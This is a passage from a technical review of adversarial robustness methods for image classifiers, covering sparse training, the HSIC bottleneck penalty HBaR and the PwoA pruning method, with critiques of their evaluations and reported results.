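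The networks were trained for 200 epochs with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and tested with PGD-20. The table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and at the end of training. The sparse networks started at 80% sparsity.

| Network and dataset | Dense, best / final | Flying Bird+, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.10 / 43.61 | 51.70 / 47.51 |
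| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 48.33 / 42.73 | 48.25 / 45.24 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.93 / 19.62 | 26.66 / 23.37 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.76 / 18.06 | 22.92 / 19.02 |

Sparsity mostly helps by reducing the robust accuracy a network loses when it trains too long. At the best checkpoint, it changes robust accuracy by only −0.27 to +0.60 points. At the end of training, it adds 0.96 to 3.90 points, because the sparse networks decline less. At 90% sparsity, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 finished 5.66 points above the dense network, though its best checkpoint was slightly below the dense network's.

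The choice of checkpoint therefore matters for the ANP-VS results. The dense ResNet-18 lost 7.49 points between its best checkpoint and its last, more than ANP-VS gained over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Madaan and colleagues published commands that train for 200 epochs and set no option for early stopping. If they reported the final network for every method, the evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that sparsity could account for around 2.5 points of the CIFAR-10 gain and one point of the CIFAR-100 gain on VGG-16.

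The baseline may not have been badly overfitted. It reached 49.85%, while the dense VGG-16 of Chen and colleagues reached only 48.33% at its best checkpoint. This is only mild evidence against overfitting as the explanation, because the attacks, bounds and training settings differ.

Sparsity alone is clearly not enough. In the 2020 comparison, ADMM removed 75% of the weights and scored 2.48 points lower than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues found that on ResNet-18, a randomly pruned network (49.32%) and a small dense one with the same number of weights (49.04%) both did worse than the full network (51.10%) at their best checkpoints. The choice of which weights to keep therefore matters, and a learned mask could have an advantage there.

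Madaan and colleagues tried to show that their mask had such an advantage with a control that separates pruning from adversarial training. They ran Bayesian pruning with ordinary training, froze the mask, and then adversarially trained the remaining network. This network was only marginally more robust than one given plain adversarial training, lost clean accuracy, and fell well short of ANP-VS. They took this as support for learning the mask on adversarial examples.

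However, the control changes two things. Its mask comes from clean images, and it stays fixed during adversarial training, whereas the ANP-VS mask can change with the weights. Chen and colleagues have results relevant to both differences. Their Robust Bird method trains a network normally for a few epochs, marks the smallest weights for removal after each epoch, and stops once the mask has settled. It then trains the sparse network adversarially with that mask. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 90% and 95% sparsity, these masks gave up to 1.27 points more robust accuracy than masks found through adversarial training. So a mask from clean images need not lead to lower robustness, at least when it removes individual weights and is found early in training.

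A fixed mask does seem to reduce robustness. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Robust Bird, which fixes its mask, reached a robust accuracy of 47.69% at best and 41.66% at the end of training, while Flying Bird, whose mask keeps changing, reached 48.43% and 44.65%. The prune-first control may therefore have done poorly because its mask was frozen, rather than because of the images used to produce it. Freezing a mask learned on adversarial examples and then retraining would test this.

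### Limits of the evaluation

Madaan and colleagues measure robust accuracy only with PGD and a transfer attack. They run PGD for up to 1,000 steps, but extra steps do little to offset the weaknesses of its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. The transfer attack doesn't need the target network's gradients, so it would do more damage than PGD if severe gradient masking made those gradients useless to an attacker. It does less damage than PGD to ANP-VS on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, robust accuracy is 71.44% under transfer and 56.21% under PGD. This rules out severe gradient masking, but not a milder form that inflates robust accuracy by a few points.

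The baseline accuracies also look high. Mądry and colleagues trained a much wider network to 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while the VGG-16 that Madaan and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training has 87.50% and 49.85%. The dense VGG-16 of Chen and colleagues has nearly the same robust accuracy at its best checkpoint but only 76.84% clean accuracy. The bound of 0.03 is 4% smaller than 8/255, which hardly explains such a large difference. The difference suggests a weak PGD attack, as does the 13.79% accuracy that the undefended network keeps on CIFAR-10.

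A weak attack distorts the comparison between methods only if it inflates some figures more than others. That could have happened here, because AutoAttack lowered the figures of some published defences far more than others, and ANP-VS leads pretrained adversarial training by less than four points. AutoAttack and ANP-VS came out at the same conference in 2020, so no AutoAttack figure was available then. Nobody appears to have published one since, or any other independent re-evaluation of ANP-VS.

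Re-running the method takes some work because the published code needs Python 3.5 and TensorFlow 1.14, and its page lists no versions for other frameworks. A useful re-test would compare the four networks from the ablation, a network given pretrained adversarial training, and a network with a random mask of the same size, each at its best and final checkpoints. Testing VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 would be enough, since the reported gain is largest there.

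## The Hilbert-Schmidt information bottleneck

PwoA, the other main method that acts on sensitivity, tries to keep a network robust without computing adversarial examples. It uses a penalty that Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021) originally proposed for unpruned networks in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*. They called it HBaR, short for "HSIC bottleneck as regularizer". HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other.

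### The information bottleneck

A layer's output contains information about the label, but also a lot of information about the image that is unrelated to the label, such as the background or the grain of the photograph. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek formulated in 1999 and which also underlies the variational pruning mask, keeps the information about the label and discards the rest. For an image $X$ with label $Y$ and a layer's output $Z$, the aim is low mutual information between $Z$ and $X$ and high mutual information between $Z$ and $Y$. The hope for robustness is that an attacker mostly changes details unrelated to the label, and these changes have little effect if $Z$ doesn't depend on those details.

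Mutual information is hard to compute because it requires the joint probability density of $X$ and $Z$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so sorting each value into ten bins gives $10^{3072}$ cells, and there are only 50,000 training images to fill them.

Another problem is that an ordinary network is deterministic. If we treat the 50,000 training images as the whole distribution, every layer that gives each image a different output has the same mutual information with the input, $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, however fragile or stable the layer is. The variational bottleneck avoids this problem by adding noise and optimising a bound, and HSIC avoids it by not using probability densities.

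### Measuring dependence with kernels

Arthur Gretton and three co-authors introduced HSIC in 2005. It uses kernels, functions that score how similar two items are. The linear kernel is the dot product $x \cdot x'$. The Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$, which equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $s$.

HSIC is large when images with similar inputs also tend to have similar outputs. Let $(X', Z')$ come from a second image drawn independently of the first. Then

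$$\text{HSIC}(X,Z) = \mathbb{E}[k_X(X,X')\,k_Z(Z,Z')] + \mathbb{E}[k_X(X,X')]\,\mathbb{E}[k_Z(Z,Z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{XZ}\big[\mathbb{E}_{X'}[k_X(X,X')]\;\mathbb{E}_{Z'}[k_Z(Z,Z')]\big].$$

If $X$ and $Z$ are independent, the three terms cancel and HSIC is zero. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

In practice one estimates HSIC from a batch of $n$ images:

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}(X,Z) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X H K_Z H), \qquad H = \mathbf{I} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

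$K_X$ is an $n \times n$ table of the similarities between each pair of inputs, and $K_Z$ is the same table for the outputs. The centring matrix $H$ subtracts row and column averages so that a constant level of similarity doesn't count as dependence. The trace multiplies matching entries of the two tables and sums the products. For a batch of 128 images, each table has 16,384 entries, and computing them takes little work compared with a training step.

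### An example with four inputs

Take four inputs with two coordinates each: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first coordinate is the label and the second is noise. With linear kernels, the input table is

$$K_X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row already sums to zero, so centring changes nothing. A unit that copies the label outputs 1, 1, −1, −1, which is also the first row of its table. Multiplying this row entry by entry with the first row of $K_X$ and summing gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4. The other rows also give 4, so the trace is 16 and the HSIC is 16/9.

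The table adds a unit that copies the noise and a unit that outputs the sum of the two coordinates. Training lowers the penalty, which is the HSIC with the input minus twice the HSIC with the label.

| Unit | HSIC with input | HSIC with label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the label | 16/9 | 16/9 | −16/9 |
| Outputs the sum | 32/9 | 16/9 | 0 |
| Copies the noise | 16/9 | 0 | 16/9 |

This is the desired ranking, but it depends on the weights. A dead unit has a penalty of zero, which ties it with the sum. If the input term had more weight than the label term, the dead unit would rank above all three.

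HSIC computed on clean images can't distinguish a robust unit from a fragile one if both have the same outputs on those images. Suppose the example had a third coordinate that is always a tenth of the label, so ±0.1. A unit that multiplies this coordinate by ten has the same clean outputs as the unit that copies the first coordinate, and therefore the same HSIC with any other variable. But an attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.2 can flip the sign of the new unit's output, while the copying unit's output can only shrink in magnitude from 1 to 0.8.

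### The HBaR penalty

Wang and colleagues add the two HSIC terms, summed over all $M$ layers, to the classification loss $L$:

$$L(\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big[\lambda_x\,\text{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y\,\text{HSIC}(Y, Z_j)\big].$$

HBaR is a training penalty, not a pruning criterion. Under adversarial training, $L$ becomes the loss on adversarial examples, but the HSIC terms still use the clean images.

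Ma, Lewis and Kleijn had already used an HSIC bottleneck in 2020 to train networks layer by layer, without backpropagation through the whole network. Wang and colleagues compared this method with HBaR and ordinary training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It reached 59.18% clean accuracy, against 95.27% for HBaR and 95.32% for ordinary training.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the input term should help. Let $h$ be a network with a single output, $d$ the number of input values, $r$ the perturbation bound, and $Z$ the output of any hidden layer. For every perturbation $\delta$ within the bound,

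$$\mathbb{E}\,|h(X+\delta) - h(X)| \;\le\; \frac{r\, d\, \sqrt{-2\log w(r)}\; M_Z}{\sigma M_F M_G}\; \text{HSIC}(X,Z) + o(r).$$

The function $w(r)$ can be any that tends to zero with $r$, and $o(r)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $r$. $M_Z$ limits the size of the function that the later layers compute, and $M_F$ and $M_G$ limit the functions associated with the two kernels. The theorem assumes that:

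- the network and its later layers are continuous and bounded;
- the kernels are universal, meaning that their functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired;
- the input values are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

The proof starts from the claim that HSIC limits the covariance between functions of the input and functions of the layer's output. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's identity equates the covariance between one input value and the network's output with $\sigma^2$ times the average slope of the output in that direction. A low HSIC would then force small slopes, so small perturbations would change the output little.

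One step in the proof doesn't follow. Stein's identity limits the average slope, but the proof requires a limit on the average absolute slope. For a standard Gaussian input, $\cos(10x)$ has an average slope of zero because its upward and downward slopes cancel, but its average absolute slope is about 6.4. A network that oscillates like this could have small average slopes and still be easy to attack.

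Rescaling is a problem here too. Scaling down a ReLU layer's outputs and scaling up the next layer's weights to match doesn't change the network's sensitivity, but it brings the outputs so close together that a Gaussian kernel of fixed width gives nearly the same value for every pair, and HSIC falls towards zero. The inequality can then hold only if its constants change to compensate, and the assumptions don't determine how large those constants are.

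Even if its assumptions hold, the bound is loose. With $r = 8/255$, $d = 3{,}072$, $w(r) = r$ and every other constant set to 1, it allows an average output change of about 250 times the HSIC. The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs need not be Gaussian. The assumption matters because it spreads the data over the whole input space, where a tiny coordinate can't always match the label as it does in the four-input example. The theorem is best read as motivation for HBaR, and the evidence that HBaR works has to come from experiments.

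### Results with adversarial training

Wang and colleagues added the penalty to three kinds of adversarial training: the standard PGD version, TRADES, and MART, which gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. The table shows how many percentage points HBaR added to each accuracy, averaged over five runs. FGSM is a single-step gradient attack, and CW is PGD with a different loss. The PGD attack takes 40 steps on MNIST and 20 elsewhere.

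| Network and dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | PGD | +0.26 | +2.58 | +4.72 | +3.90 | +4.95 |
| | TRADES | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.22 | +0.42 | +0.33 |
| | MART | −0.06 | +0.52 | +1.09 | +1.17 | +1.63 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | +1.02 | +1.18 | +0.78 | +0.63 | +1.04 |
| | TRADES | +0.03 | +0.34 | +0.56 | +0.93 | +0.05 |
| | MART | +0.29 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.41 | +0.24 |
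| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD | +1.28 | +1.16 | +0.58 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| | TRADES | −0.05 | +0.65 | +0.84 | +0.87 | +0.82 |
| | MART | −0.42 | +1.15 | +2.35 | +1.38 | +1.51 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | PGD | +3.93 | +1.74 | +1.83 | +0.95 | +0.70 |
| | TRADES | +0.26 | +0.38 | +0.61 | +0.52 | +0.55 |
| | MART | +0.51 | +0.55 | +1.97 | +1.58 | +0.12 |

HBaR's gains in robust accuracy persist under AutoAttack, but they are small. Over the nine CIFAR rows, HBaR adds 1.08 points on average under PGD-20 and 0.60 under AutoAttack. Two of the nine AutoAttack gains, 0.05 and 0.12, are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain is on MNIST with standard adversarial training, where AutoAttack accuracy rises from 86.62% to 91.57%. Clean accuracy mostly improves or holds steady, so the robustness gains don't depend on lowering it.

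The ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training scores 41.17% under CW and 43.42% under AutoAttack, which looks wrong because AutoAttack should be the harder test. The network's true robust accuracy can't be above 41.17%, so its gain of 1.04 points under AutoAttack is less reliable than the other gains.

Wang and colleagues report each network at its last epoch, so part of the gain could come from reduced robust overfitting, as with sparsity. They don't give results at the best checkpoint, which would settle this.

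Their ablation also fits poorly with the theorem. A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES alone has 52.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding only the input term, the one the theorem justifies, lowers this to 45.33%. Adding only the label term gives 51.50%, and adding both gives 53.53%. Making both weights about ten times larger gives 52.78%, almost the same as with no penalty. On MNIST the input term contributes more, with 90.95% for that term alone and 88.21% for the label term alone.

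### Results without adversarial training

HBaR reportedly also gives some robustness to networks trained only on clean images. A ResNet-18 trained with HBaR on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 34.85% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 8.57% after ordinary training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The result depends heavily on the loss weights. The table varies $\lambda_x$ with $\lambda_y$ fixed at 0.05, and its second column gives the HSIC between the input and the last hidden layer.

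| $\lambda_x$ | HSIC with input | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.45 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 95.45 | 5.23 |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 95.44 | 23.73 |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 95.35 | 34.85 |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 95.13 | 15.80 |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 95.13 | 8.43 |

Raising $\lambda_x$ from 0.006 to 0.007 more than halves the robust accuracy, although HSIC with the input keeps falling. The ordinary network has the lowest HSIC of the six and is one of the least robust. Like vulnerability, HSIC with the input doesn't reliably predict which of two networks will better resist an attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the label term, which keeps the information that classification needs. The label term matters, since a network trained with only the classification loss and the input term collapsed to 10.03% clean accuracy, the same dead-unit outcome as in the four-input example.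 But it doesn't explain why robust accuracy peaks over such a narrow range of $\lambda_x$.

On MNIST, the best setting without adversarial training reached 8.33% accuracy under PGD-40, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Wang and colleagues call the gain without adversarial training modest. They tested these networks with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but published the results only as a chart. When Jian and colleagues pruned a robust CIFAR-10 network using only the classification loss and this penalty on clean images, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%.

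### Kernel width and choice of layers

HBaR leaves several choices open besides the two weights. Wang and colleagues use a linear kernel for the label and Gaussian kernels for the input and the layers, with width $5\sqrt{d}$ for a quantity with $d$ values. This width is so large that the input kernel is at least 0.98 for any two images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and over such a narrow range a Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear one.

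That matters because the usual argument for HSIC is that it detects non-linear dependence. In the four-input example, consider a unit that outputs the product of the two coordinates. The input determines the unit's output, yet the linear HSIC between them is zero. With Gaussian kernels and an input width of 1, the unit's HSIC with the input is 76% of that of a unit that copies one coordinate. With an input width of $5\sqrt{2}$, it is 2%.

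However, the published code may not follow the printed formula. Gaussian kernels never exceed 1, so the trace formula can't give a value much above 1, but Wang and colleagues report HSIC values of up to 56. Their values for the label never exceed 9.00, one less than the number of classes. Both facts would fit a normalised version of HSIC. If the code uses one, the effect of the kernel width also depends on the normalisation, and the theorem is about a different quantity from the one in the experiments.

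The choice of layers matters even more. Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, trained a VGG-16 on clean CIFAR-10 images with a similar HSIC penalty and tested it with a ten-step PGD attack. Penalising any one of the first four convolutional blocks alone gave at most 0.05% robust accuracy, while penalising any one of the last three groups of layers alone gave 3.27% to 9.85%. Penalising every layer gave 25.61%, and penalising only those last three groups together gave 35.86%.

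The method also uses HSIC as a pruning criterion, switching off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that have the lowest HSIC with the label. This mask raised robust accuracy from 12.39% to 35.86% when combined with the penalty, but did not help an ordinarily trained network.

### Later tests and criticism

The strongest criticism of bottleneck defences concerns the variational kind. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz et al., 2021) re-tested these models after earlier papers had reported that they could match or beat adversarial training. On MNIST, the models kept more than 10% accuracy against a perturbation of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image uniformly grey. No classifier can beat guessing on identical images, so the PGD attack was failing. With more random restarts, accuracy fell to zero.

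On CIFAR-10, some of their undefended networks, trained on clean images without a bottleneck, scored higher under a 20-step PGD attack than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training. Under a stronger mix of attacks, those networks scored zero and the best bottleneck model scored 15.8%, with large differences between random seeds. They concluded that information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. They didn't test HSIC, but their result shows that a PGD-20 score of 34.85% is weak evidence of robustness for a network trained without adversarial examples.

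Xu and colleagues come closest to an independent replication of HBaR, and their results are not encouraging for clean training. With their HSIC penalty, a ResNet-18 reached only 3.85% accuracy under PGD, or 5.37% with the channel mask, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 34.85% on the same architecture. The training settings differ, which again suggests that the effect is fragile.

An attack that maximises the whole training loss, including the HSIC terms, cut the VGG-16's robust accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%. With 100 steps instead of ten, the same attack cut it only to 22.64%. A longer attack should do more damage, so this suggests that the gradients are unreliable and the true robust accuracy is lower than either figure.

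Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.66 points across five attacks with adversarial training. They didn't run AutoAttack, and some of their baselines are weak. Their WideResNet-28-10 with standard adversarial training reached 9.74% on CIFAR-100 under PGD-10, while Wang and colleagues got 26.05% with the same architecture. Their CW attack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%, so it can't have been working.

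Research on both kinds of bottleneck continues. *H-SPLID* (2025) adapted the HBaR code and used both AutoAttack and PGD. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still treats adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence. On unpruned networks, HBaR is best supported as an addition to adversarial training, where it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly half a percentage point on the CIFAR datasets.

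## Pruning with the Hilbert-Schmidt penalty on clean images

PwoA applies the HBaR penalty without any adversarial training of its own. Jian and colleagues designed it for cases where one group uses a lot of resources to adversarially train a network, then publishes it. Another group wants to run that network on a small device, such as a programmable chip, but lacks the resources for more adversarial training during pruning. PwoA needs only the published network and clean images. It trains the pruned network to copy the original's outputs while applying the penalty and pushing most of the weights to zero.

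### Copying the robust network's outputs

Training starts with two copies of the robust network, a fixed teacher $T$ and a student $h_\theta$ that ends up with a small fraction of its original weights. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is a standard technique called knowledge distillation.

The student copies the teacher's probabilities for every class, not just its decision. The softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities:

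$$T^\tau(x)_j = \frac{e^{T(x)_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{T(x)_i/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. If the teacher scores three classes 6, 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. PwoA uses a temperature of 30, which gives 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%, so the losing classes matter almost as much as the winner. The distillation loss is the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's:

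$$L_D(\theta) = \tau^2\, \mathbb{E}_X\big[\text{KL}(h_\theta^\tau(X),\, T^\tau(X))\big].$$

A student that scores the same image 6, 2 and 0 has a loss of 0.11. At such a high temperature, the loss is almost exactly half the variance of the gaps between the student's scores and the teacher's, so the student effectively copies raw scores. This is probably a good choice, because *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which also distilled robust networks on clean images, found that copying raw scores passed on more robustness than copying probabilities, by 25 points for one teacher.

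With the HBaR penalty and a limit $k_l$ on the number of non-zero weights in each layer $l$, the full objective that Jian and colleagues give is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda L_D(\theta) + \lambda_x \sum_{l=1}^{M} \text{HSIC}(X, Z_l) - \lambda_y \sum_{l=1}^{M} \text{HSIC}(Y, Z_l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta_l\|_0 \le k_l \text{ for every } l .$$

$Z_l$ is the output of layer $l$. The objective has no classification loss, so only the last HSIC term uses the image labels.

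### The largest weights survive

Gradient descent can't enforce a limit on the number of non-zero weights. PwoA therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), the solver behind Ye and colleagues' pruning method. ADMM keeps a second, sparse copy of each layer's weights, $\theta'_l$, and a running record, $u_l$, of how far the two copies disagree. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the weights by gradient descent for an epoch on the objective plus the penalty $\sum_l \frac{\rho_l}{2}\|\theta_l - \theta'_l + u_l\|^2$, which pulls $\theta_l$ towards $\theta'_l - u_l$.
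2. Project: set $\theta'_l$ to $\theta_l + u_l$, keep the $k_l$ entries with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.
3. Update the record: add $\theta_l - \theta'_l$ to $u_l$.

Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and may keep two. The first projection keeps 0.9 and −0.5, and the record becomes 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.1. The penalty then pulls the third weight towards −0.4. Suppose the network needs that weight, so it falls only to 0.3 over the next epoch, while the second weight shrinks to −0.35 and the fourth to 0.05. Adding the record gives 0.9, −0.35, 0.7 and 0.15, and the projection keeps the first and third. In the following epoch, the penalty pulls the third weight up towards 0.7 and pushes the second towards zero.

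The strength of the pull, $\rho_l$, starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.35 at each iteration until it reaches 1, which takes 16 increases. After 50 epochs, the weights are nearly but not exactly sparse. PwoA then keeps the $k_l$ largest weights of each layer, permanently removes the rest, and fine-tunes the remaining weights on the same objective for another 100 epochs (20 on MNIST). Every layer has the same pruning rate.

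The pruning criterion is therefore weight magnitude. HSIC can affect which weights are pruned only by changing which ones become large during the first 50 epochs.

The HSIC penalty probably has little influence on what PwoA removes. Jian and colleagues set the loss weights so that, after the first epoch, the ADMM penalty is ten times the distillation term, which is ten times the HSIC term. HSIC therefore starts as a minor part of the objective, although a small loss term can still have a large gradient. The HSIC penalty also applies during fine-tuning, when the mask can no longer change, so any benefit could come from that stage. Comparing the masks produced with and without the HSIC penalty would show whether it affects pruning.

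### Pruning on clean images alone

The ablation tests four combinations of losses on clean images, all with the same solver. The MNIST network is a LeNet, and the CIFAR networks are WideResNet-34-10s from LBGAT, a form of adversarial training that an ordinary classifier helps guide. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network before pruning | Pruning rate | Classification loss | Classification + HSIC | Distillation | Distillation + HSIC (PwoA) |
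|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 91.57 | 4× | 0.00 | 47.49 | 89.28 | 90.00 |
| | 8× | 0.00 | 40.71 | 86.48 | 87.37 |
| | 16× | 0.00 | 13.04 | 76.00 | 77.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 52.61 | 4× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.26 | 49.03 |
| | 8× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 44.87 | 46.09 |
| | 16× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.01 | 43.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 28.93 | 4× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.52 | 26.44 |
| | 8× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 23.34 | 24.20 |
| | 16× | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.11 | 21.43 |

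Pruning with the ordinary classification loss destroys all robustness on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-100 it does so even at 2×, when half the weights remain. At 4×, however, clean accuracy rises from 88.24% to 93.59% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.66% to 71.55% on CIFAR-100. The methods of Ye and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues also fall to 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 when they prune without adversarial examples, with clean accuracy near 80%.

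Retraining on clean images seems to reduce robustness more than removing weights does. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) saw a similar collapse without pruning. They reset the last few blocks of a robust WideResNet and retrained only those blocks on clean images. Robustness held, and even rose slightly, when they reset just the final layers, but it dropped suddenly as they reset more blocks. When they retrained a whole robust network for a new task, they preserved its robustness with a distillation-like loss that keeps the network from forgetting what it had learned.

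The distillation loss starts at zero, with no gradient, because the student begins as an exact copy of the teacher. At first, only the pull towards sparsity moves the weights, and distillation then corrects the changes this causes. The classification loss is far from zero at the start because a robust network misclassifies many clean images. Its gradient pushes the weights towards using any pattern that helps on clean images, including the fragile ones that adversarial training taught the network to ignore.

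This also explains why a loss on clean images can preserve robustness. Like HSIC, and for the same reason, matching the teacher on clean images doesn't distinguish a robust unit from a fragile one with the same clean outputs. The robustness must come mainly from the inherited weights, and distillation helps because it puts little pressure on the network to change them.

Jian and colleagues tested this by adding the classification loss back into PwoA on CIFAR-100 at a 4× pruning rate, with a weight of 1,000 on the distillation term.

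| Weight on classification loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.92 | 26.44 |
| 0.01 | 61.74 | 25.31 |
| 0.1 | 65.03 | 22.52 |
| 1 | 78.66 | 0.08 |

A penalty weight of 1, a thousandth of the distillation weight, was enough to eliminate almost all robustness. Clean accuracy rose to 18 points above the original network's.

Weaker attacks would have hidden much of the collapse. The CIFAR-10 network pruned at 4× with the classification loss kept 48.47% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, but only 2.47% under PGD-10 and 0.74% under PGD-20. On MNIST, PGD-10 is a poor test because its step size is 0.01, so ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.1, although the bound is 0.3. It is weaker there than FGSM, since the unpruned LeNet scores 97.53% under PGD-10 and 96.02% under FGSM.

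### What the HSIC penalty adds

Without distillation, the HSIC penalty preserves some robustness on MNIST, where it raises AutoAttack accuracy from zero to 47.49% at 4×, but none on the CIFAR datasets. The difference may come partly from the starting networks. The MNIST LeNet's accuracies match, to two decimals, those of the LeNet that Wang and colleagues adversarially trained with HBaR, so the penalty may be preserving robustness that it helped produce during training. The CIFAR networks were trained with a method that has no HSIC term.

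With distillation, the penalty adds 0.72 to 1.32 points across the nine comparisons, with an average of 1.03. At 4× on CIFAR-10 it adds 0.77 points to the 48.26% that distillation reaches alone. The gain is largest at 16× on every dataset. Clean accuracy never changes by more than 0.34 points. It drops slightly in two of the nine cases that Jian and colleagues report, although they write that the penalty consistently improves it too.

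PwoA preserves most of the original robustness but doesn't add to it. At 4×, the pruned networks' robust accuracy is 1.57 points below the original on MNIST, 3.58 on CIFAR-10 and 2.49 on CIFAR-100. At 16×, the gaps are 14.36, 9.28 and 7.50 points, so the CIFAR-100 network has lost about a quarter of its robust accuracy. The HSIC penalty recovers only a small part of the robustness lost to pruning.

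At pruning rates of 8× and above, replacing some clean training images with adversarial examples raises robust accuracy about two to four times as much as the HSIC penalty does on clean images. When Jian and colleagues replaced 20% of the clean images with PGD-10 examples, PwoA's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.04 points at 4×, 3.98 at 8× and 5.11 at 16×. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 0.87, 2.26 and 3.85 points.

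### Smaller dense networks

Jian and colleagues also compared pruning with training a small network from scratch. They built "Lite" versions of the WideResNet with fewer filters in each layer, so that each had about as many weights as the network pruned at 4×, 8× or 16×, and trained them for 100 epochs on PGD-10 examples. The pruned network was more robust at every size. At 16×, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.47 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 7.35 points higher on CIFAR-100, which implies that the Lite networks reached about 33% and 14%.

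This gap is larger than the 2.2 points under PGD that Ye and colleagues found at a similar reduction in size, but they used the same kind of adversarial training for both networks. Here the pruned network inherits its weights from a large network trained with LBGAT, while the small one had only standard adversarial training and no teacher.

A small network that learned from the same teacher would be a fairer baseline. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that a student distilled from a robust teacher is more robust than a normally trained network, and that using adversarial examples in the distillation makes it even more robust. The "Lite" results show that pruning a published robust network beats simple adversarial training at the same size, but they don't separate the benefit of pruning from the benefit of the teacher.

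The comparison also matches the networks by number of weights, not speed. PwoA deletes individual weights, so a "Lite" network of the same size would usually run faster on ordinary hardware.

### Other networks and other teachers

Jian and colleagues say that PwoA can prune any robust network, whatever its architecture or training method. Piras and colleagues re-ran PwoA on two smaller networks at higher pruning rates. They used teachers from another pruning project and extended the code to SVHN. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

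| Network and dataset | Teacher | 10× | 20× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.48 | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 45.09 | 30.49 | 26.39 | 15.43 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 42.08 | 42.66 | 39.50 | 29.58 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 44.62 | 38.95 | 35.20 | 21.46 |

The ResNet-18 results agree well with the original paper. At 10×, the network loses 4.13 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on SVHN. The VGG-16 loses 14.60 points on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy falls from 80.18% to 67.50%, so the student failed to copy its teacher even on clean images. One possible cause is the loss weights, which Jian and colleagues tune for each dataset and which may also need tuning for each architecture.

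Removing whole filters reduces accuracy much more than removing single weights. Jian and colleagues left filter pruning to future work, but Piras and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At 10× compression, the network's accuracy was 28.56% with whole filters removed and 45.35% with single weights removed.

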